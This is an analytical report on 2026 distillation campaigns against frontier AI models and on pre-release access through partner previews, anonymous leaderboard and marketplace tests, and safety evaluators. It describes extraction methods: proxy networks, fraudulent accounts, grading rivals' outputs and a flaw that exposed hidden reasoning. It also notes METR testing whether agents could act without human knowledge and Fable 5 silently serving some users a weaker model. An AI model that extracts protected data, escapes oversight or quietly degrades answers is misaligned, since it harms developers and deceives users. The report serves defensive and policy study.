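In 2026, AI companies and the US government described campaigns in which extractors collected millions of answers, compared with the thousands that laboratory researchers had used to train their surrogate models.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

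| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Why Anthropic named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
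| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The average account made only about 670 exchanges, which is not much for a programmer and too few to fill one of the 1,500-query windows that the June detector needed. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

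Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. These services spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers.

DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. A developer can have its own model attempt a problem several times, ask Claude to score the attempts, and train the model towards the ones that score well. Hiding Claude's reasoning would do little to stop this, because the developer needs only the scores.

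Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the campaign ran at a steady rate for 90 days (Anthropic doesn't give its length), half of one day's traffic would be about 72,000 exchanges, or 14 times the number of answers Allouah and colleagues used to teach a small model school mathematics. This suggests that large-scale copying may start within a day of publication. The developer could delay the release, but that would make customers wait as well as copiers.

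### The American advisory

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the list of accused companies. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, but the passage quoted by CNAS (2026), an American think tank, names no companies.

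According to the agencies, the companies send requests directly to a developer's API, through cloud providers, through aggregators that strip out information about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If one route closes, their software automatically switches to another.

The agencies recommend three measures:

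- **Detection.** Developers should look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more use than one person could explain.
- **Altered answers.** They should subtly change their responses to suspected extractors, to make the answers less useful for training.
- **Shared intelligence.** Model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators should compare their records, since each may see only part of a campaign.

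None of these measures hides unpublished models. The agencies were evidently concerned with models that the extractors could already reach.

### Whether the copied models were public

The advisory names dozens of copied models, so it is the best available test of how much copying a publication gate would have prevented. Its dates need checking first, because the agencies say that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released those two models in December 2024 and January 2025, months before that period ended.

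| Model on DeepSeek's list | Opened to the public | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Roughly |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
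| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI sold no models under the last two names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* also dates GPT-5 to August 2025.

Most of these models therefore came out too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek kept releasing updates under the same names, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 that August, which may partly explain the mismatch. The agencies seem to have used names equally loosely for MiniMax. They say it copied Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2.

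Updates can't explain how DeepSeek could have copied three models by mid-2025 when their developers released them in August and September. It is much more likely that the copying continued after mid-2025 and someone recorded the wrong end date than that DeepSeek had access to unpublished models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such access would be a more serious exposure than any known incident, and the agencies would hardly have left readers to infer it from a list.

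Moonshot's list is also untidy. It includes GPT-3, although OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025, and GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. It also lists one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. The nickname is the only name that could refer to an unpublished model, because Google tested the model under it on a public leaderboard shortly before release. But people kept using the nickname after the release, so it could also refer to the published model.

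Except for the names that match no product, every model on the lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun was public by the time of the advisory, at least as an open preview. GPT-5.5, which the agencies say Z.AI copied, was also public by then. Apart from the dating error, nothing indicates that any of this copying happened before release, so a gate would probably not have stopped any of it.

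The introduction to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one distillation case that involved "Fable or Mythos-class models". The case probably involved Fable, because it is the only one of the two on general sale and the agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

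These records may also omit some campaigns, because a developer that found a rival copying its secret model might not disclose the copying, to avoid revealing that the model exists.

### Protected reasoning in July 2026

OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and keeps the full version encrypted. On 30 September 2026, it disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that outsiders had found a way to read the full version.

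*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign that used ordinary requests to make a model reproduce its protected reasoning in readable form. The attackers exploited a flaw that let reasoning from one conversation carry over into another, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000.

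The July peak averaged four prompts per user, fewer than in the campaigns against Claude, so a limit on each account's requests would not have helped. The figures count attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. OpenAI's description of the flaw is more convincing than its claim about who was behind the activity, because outside researchers independently reported a similar weakness in August and a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

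### How well the new defences work

OpenAI published test results for its improved defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the details. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, which had access only to what an outside customer would see and could change their approach after each reply.

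| What the attacker wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original defences | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences | Attacks needed for 1,000 successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,850 and 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 and 111,000 |

The last column, calculated by division, shows that the defences make extraction require far more attempts but don't make it impossible. A group with 15,000 accounts, as many as OpenAI counted in July, could make 500,000 attempts with about 33 from each. But nearly all of those attempts would fail, and each failure would give OpenAI a chance to notice.

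Several defences changed between the two tests. OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse requests for its reasoning. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including data it passes to other programs. The API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older, less protected models can no longer read a newer model's reasoning. Because the model also changed, the test can't show how much each measure contributed. OpenAI used its own attackers, and real attackers might think of methods they didn't.

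To show why a model's reasoning is worth protecting, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on programming and defensive security work done by an Astra-class model. One copy learned from the summaries that customers see, and the other from the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems.

| Security test | Student's reasoning allowance | Score with summaries | Score with full reasoning |
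|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The full reasoning helped when the students had plenty of room to think and hurt in the last case, when they didn't. Summaries don't protect a model completely, since the student that learned from them still did fairly well. Its score on SEC-bench Pro rose by 29 points during reinforcement learning, much more than the advantage that full reasoning gave on either test. A rival therefore has to do a good deal of training itself, though that training may have worked only because of what the student had already learned from the summaries.

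Anthropic had reported similar progress a month earlier in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), writing that "early evidence" pointed to a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that extractors harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

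These percentages describe only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. If an extractor learned to look like an ordinary customer, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued. 日本時事新聞 reports that the figures also cover only Anthropic's own infrastructure, while extractors have used cloud platforms too. Even after a 99% cut, a campaign that used to collect a million pieces of reasoning would still get 10,000, about twice as many as the school mathematics experiment needed.

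OpenAI still closes accounts to limit copying. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. The increase could mean that OpenAI is catching a larger share of extractors, or that there are more of them.

### What honest customers pay

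Anthropic's new classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is a small inconvenience to someone who asks a few questions a day. It matters more to a company whose AI agent makes 100 requests to finish one job. At exactly 0.1%, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one request fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

In practice, errors probably cluster. Most customers would never notice the classifiers, while a few whose work resembles extraction would run into them constantly.

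Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also charge for a blocked request, even though the customer gets no answer. Anthropic listed these charges as a drawback, along with the software changes it asked some developers to make. The charges do prevent extractors from retrying for free, but an honest customer would still have reason to expect a refund, and at such a low error rate refunds would cost Anthropic little.

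OpenAI has not published a rate of wrongly blocked requests, but its changes also affect ordinary software. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. Under the new rules, a change to an earlier message makes the API discard the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages without editing old ones, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations.

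Some customers object to hidden reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for these tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a faulty process may run longer before anyone stops it. The complaint is fair, but it applies more to OpenAI's general policy than to the November changes, because customers were already seeing only summaries. A summary may reveal that an agent has misunderstood its task, but it can also omit the detail that would have alerted the user.

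Altering answers, as the agencies advise, carries a bigger risk than blocking customers, because a blocked customer knows that something has gone wrong. If a developer mistook a hospital for an extractor and quietly gave it worse answers, the hospital's staff might rely on them. An extractor would probably notice sooner, because the agencies say the accused companies have sophisticated tests for such countermeasures. In laboratory experiments, altered answers often did little to stop copying.

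Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required prior approval for anyone who runs a service that connects third parties directly to its models, but not for companies that only build a model into their own products. Of the new measures, this is the closest to a gate for published models, because it restricts who may pass on access. The same policy forbids customers from using OpenAI's models to grade or select training data for a competing model. Extractors who already use fraudulent accounts are unlikely to obey, but the rule gives OpenAI clear grounds for closing those accounts.

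### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made no public reply to Anthropic's February accusations, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Their silence doesn't show whether the accusations are true, since they might have feared giving themselves away or, if innocent, seen no benefit in a public argument with an American competitor.

AI CERTs also reports that critics accused Anthropic of having a political motive and pointed out that it was itself being sued over copying data. That makes its indignation less persuasive but doesn't change who sent the requests. Anthropic does have a political interest, since it used the February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. In November, OpenAI called for tighter limits and for sanctions on foreign companies that extract American models' abilities.

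Statements from others give the accusations some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models for distillation and had used disguised third-party routes. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but these partners may well be competitors with the same interest in the outcome. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may be repeating what the companies told them.

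The size of the campaigns is harder to judge than their existence. AI CERTs notes that legitimate large-scale testing can look like extraction. Proxy networks also carry unrelated customers' requests, so the totals could include some of those. The agencies report that MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve the company's own software. This broke Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it is different from training a model on Claude's answers. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, most of which concerned programming, may therefore have been ordinary work. Anthropic maintains that the volume and structure of the prompts distinguish them from normal use.

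The accusers also disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. Anthropic says that their recent advances depend "in significant part" on it. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

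If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so copied answers can't have supplied most of the Chinese models' knowledge. But they could have added valuable skills late in training, when a few thousand good examples can make a large difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are enough to add such skills, but too few to support the claim that copying Claude was the core of its work. The agencies' claim also covers copying from GPT, Gemini and Grok models, for which the agencies give no separate totals.

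Independent auditors could settle some of this by reading the companies' logs in confidence. They could check whether the accounts acted together, what they requested and how strong their link to each rival company is. But the logs don't record what happens to an answer after it is sent, so the auditors would also need the rival's training records to find out whether it trained on those answers and how much its model improved.

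## Unpublished models exposed on purpose: previews, anonymous tests and outside review

Developers also deliberately let outsiders use unpublished models. They share these models with business partners and safety evaluators, and test them on public websites under made-up names. A strict publication gate would rule out the anonymous tests and move partner and evaluator access off the public interface.

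### Previews for chosen partners

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase in April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

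The partners called Mythos through Anthropic's API and three cloud platforms, so each of those endpoints had to check permission for this one model.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic also learned that the slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws, which people still had to do. The organisations it added that month had to meet its security requirements first. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

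Anthropic chose the partners itself and did not publish a full list. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the first group did not include CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

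A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this broader access with Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations.

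The contrast is weaker for the unpublished model. Most people in OpenAI's programme got existing models that refused fewer security requests. Only the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI first gave access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, so it still chose who could use the model, but a small firm could at least apply through a standard identity check.

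A preview can leak the partners' secrets as well as the developer's. A partner's requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and an intruder who reached stored requests could find those flaws and attack them. Outsiders gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default to watch for misuse, and OpenAI warned that it might restrict its most permissive models for customers who want no data stored.

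### Anonymous models on a leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess players are rated from the results of their games. Developers can test models there before releasing them.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, defines an unreleased model as one with no open weights and no public API or service. The definition dates from 2024 and comes from LMSYS, which created the site. Arena gives such a model an anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes on it, unless the developer withdraws it sooner. Arena then tells the developer the result privately and removes the model. The developer also receives visitors' conversations, after software has removed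 personal details. Any developer may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows.

A developer can also put a model on Arena openly before its general release. The developer must then publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of its score appearing, and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical to the tested one. Meta's Llama 4 probably influenced this rule. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version to suit human preferences.

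In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the anonymous tests using battles they collected between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

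"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, objected that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best score, which would partly reflect luck. To measure the luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

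LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The copies' margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% ranges, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about two standard deviations, or 22 points, above its true level.

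LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The two figures are compatible, because luck affects scores less when there are more votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poorer guide. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also noted that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves.

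Real variants of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage of testing many of them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They also checked 394 leads of one model over the next on another leaderboard, and all but three were too small to be statistically convincing even if there had been no hidden testing.

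Anonymous tests give developers data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

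LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its policy had been public since March 2024 and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI had tested. It promised to mark some scores as provisional, and its current policy does this for every model tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. But Arena has not adopted the two main recommendations, to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on the number of variants tested at a time, such as three.

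### Free models with no maker's name

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lets customers build software on anonymous models. It first opened one, Quasar Alpha, to all its users in April 2025, according to OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025). Access was free, and both OpenRouter and the model's unnamed developer could study the logged prompts and answers. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026, users still give their data in exchange for access. Each listing must disclose whether the developer will train on that data.

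The current example on OpenRouter's *Stealth* page is Crouton Alpha, which appeared in November 2026. It is free and accepts about a million tokens of input. Its developer may keep the prompts but does not train on them. This reverses the arrangement for Mythos 5, because anyone with an account can use Crouton Alpha but the public isn't told who made it. A developer that allows both arrangements needs to record who may know a model's maker separately from who may call the model.

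The secrecy of anonymous tests is easily broken. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenRouter's staff disguised error messages and message numbers from an unreleased OpenAI model, but users recognised how the model split text.

Anonymous access also makes copying harder to police. OpenRouter gives the developer a scrambled identifier for each user and forbids trying to identify the user. This protects honest customers, but the developer then can't check whether a heavy user works for a rival. The agreement also forbids extracting data and exceeding rate limits, though someone extracting data through fraudulent accounts would presumably ignore those rules.

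### Access for safety evaluators

Evaluators often get more access than paying customers do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' full reasoning, which is what extractors try to steal. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

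METR showed the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication. They could not veto it, but each could decide which of its own secrets appeared in it. METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving its material for publication, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant. METR relies on good relations with the companies it examines, so its report may be gentler than one from an inspector with legal powers.

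Evaluators also have to keep the models secret. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unpublished model, and they refer to it by a codename. This would limit what an eavesdropper or a careless colleague could reveal, although METR's database mistake shows that stored answers can still leak.

Governments also test unpublished models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements that let CAISI, a centre within NIST, test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. Someone who stole an evaluator's key might therefore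 get a more dangerous model than any customer has.

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published figures on how long they had. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
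| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Access is of limited use to outside evaluators if a developer grants it only days before launch.

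### Whether a strict gate costs too much

The best argument for keeping unpublished models off public interfaces is that their safeguards may not be ready. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards set so cautiously that they also sent some legitimate security work to a weaker model. If the same model had appeared anonymously on a public website in May, the public would have tested those safeguards before Anthropic was satisfied with them.

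A small group of named partners is also easier to watch than a crowd of anonymous visitors.

Anonymous models are also hard to rely on because OpenRouter can withdraw them without notice. If a small company builds its customer service on one, the service may stop working overnight. Researchers may publish results that nobody can repeat. Developers eventually retire published models too, but they usually tell customers the date in advance.

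Opponents of strict gating reply that laboratories can't anticipate everything real users will do. OpenAI says it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them over time. That is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it because developers seldom say which faults a preview revealed.

One well-documented complaint concerns a published model, Fable 5. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that it silently gave some people working on advanced AI a less capable model's answers. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make every such switch visible. Critics had found the fault, which the company had misjudged, by reading a 319-page safety document, so the case is a better argument for publishing documents early than for opening models early.

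Defenders have a stronger claim to early access, because waiting for publication would leave them less time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If a hospital's software supplier can find a flaw in April and repair it by August, criminals with a similar model in December won't be able to exploit it.

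The third objection is that outsiders can't examine a model that a company uses only internally, however much it affects the company's research or security. A gate would keep such a model hidden indefinitely if the company never chose to sell it.

Developers can meet most of these needs by giving access to named users. They can give defenders and evaluators their own accounts at a separate address, as METR's review and the government tests show in principle, and serve only published models through the public interface. They could also invite a few thousand ordinary customers to a preview under their own names. Of the three practices, only anonymous testing needs a public interface, and its main benefits are votes and free data.

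But named access lets the developer choose its critics. A company could invite friendly reviewers, or stop inviting one whose last report was embarrassing. Opening a model to everyone avoids that problem, and so would giving independent evaluators a legal right of access.

### What current rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified evaluators. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the cases in the table, only GPT-5 came close to that. Signatories report their findings to the EU's AI Office, but not in full to the public. Because these duties centre on models offered in the EU, the code probably has less effect on a model that stays inside an American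 company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal models more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using these models internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

The law also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model of this size. Deployment includes giving other organisations a model to use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. METR's access would therefore not require a report. Project Glasswing probably would require one if Mythos Preview is above the threshold, because the partners used the model for their own security work. Anthropic did publish a safety document for the model. An anonymous leaderboard test is harder to classify,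 because the developer could call it an evaluation.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to let the public use an unpublished model, so both are compatible with a strict gate.

### Designs between open and closed

The most detailed rules for restricted access are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October 2026. The lowest tier is open to individuals, who may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Existing Glasswing members are moving into this tier.

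| Design | How Anthropic applies it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Photo identification for individuals; registration details for organisations | A verified person shares access |
| Separate credentials for each partner | Access only in assigned workspaces or roles; up to 75 users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest | One of the permitted users loses an account |
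| Expiry dates | In the lowest tier, keys that last at most seven days | A thief uses the key the same day |
| Restricted outputs | Clients of an approved security service see only work that its staff have reviewed | The staff miss something |
| Public record without public access | Mythos 5.2 has a public page with prices and test results | Rivals and criminals know what to look for |

With seven-day keys, the first xAI exposure would have lasted at most a week. Anthropic will stop accepting such keys even in the lowest tier from 15 December 2026, and the higher tiers on its own API already require customers to switch them off. Customers' systems will instead prove their identity each time they need temporary access. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive security models to use phishing-resistant logins.

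Limiting the number of people with access helps less. Even 25 users in each of 200 organisations would add up to 5,000 people, enough to make a leak almost certain at the error rate assumed earlier.

Outsiders gained access to Mythos through another company's systems, and Anthropic's resale rules address that weakness. Members may not use the programme to serve their own clients without separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients send their own prompts. A firm can still break these rules, but firms that want to comply now know whether sharing is allowed.

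A developer can restrict a model's outputs to publish most of the model while withholding its most dangerous uses. The public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, and they score 74.6% and 75.3% on one test of scientific work. The restrictions on Mythos therefore protect its skills in areas such as hacking and biology, but a rival that wants to copy its other abilities can query Fable.
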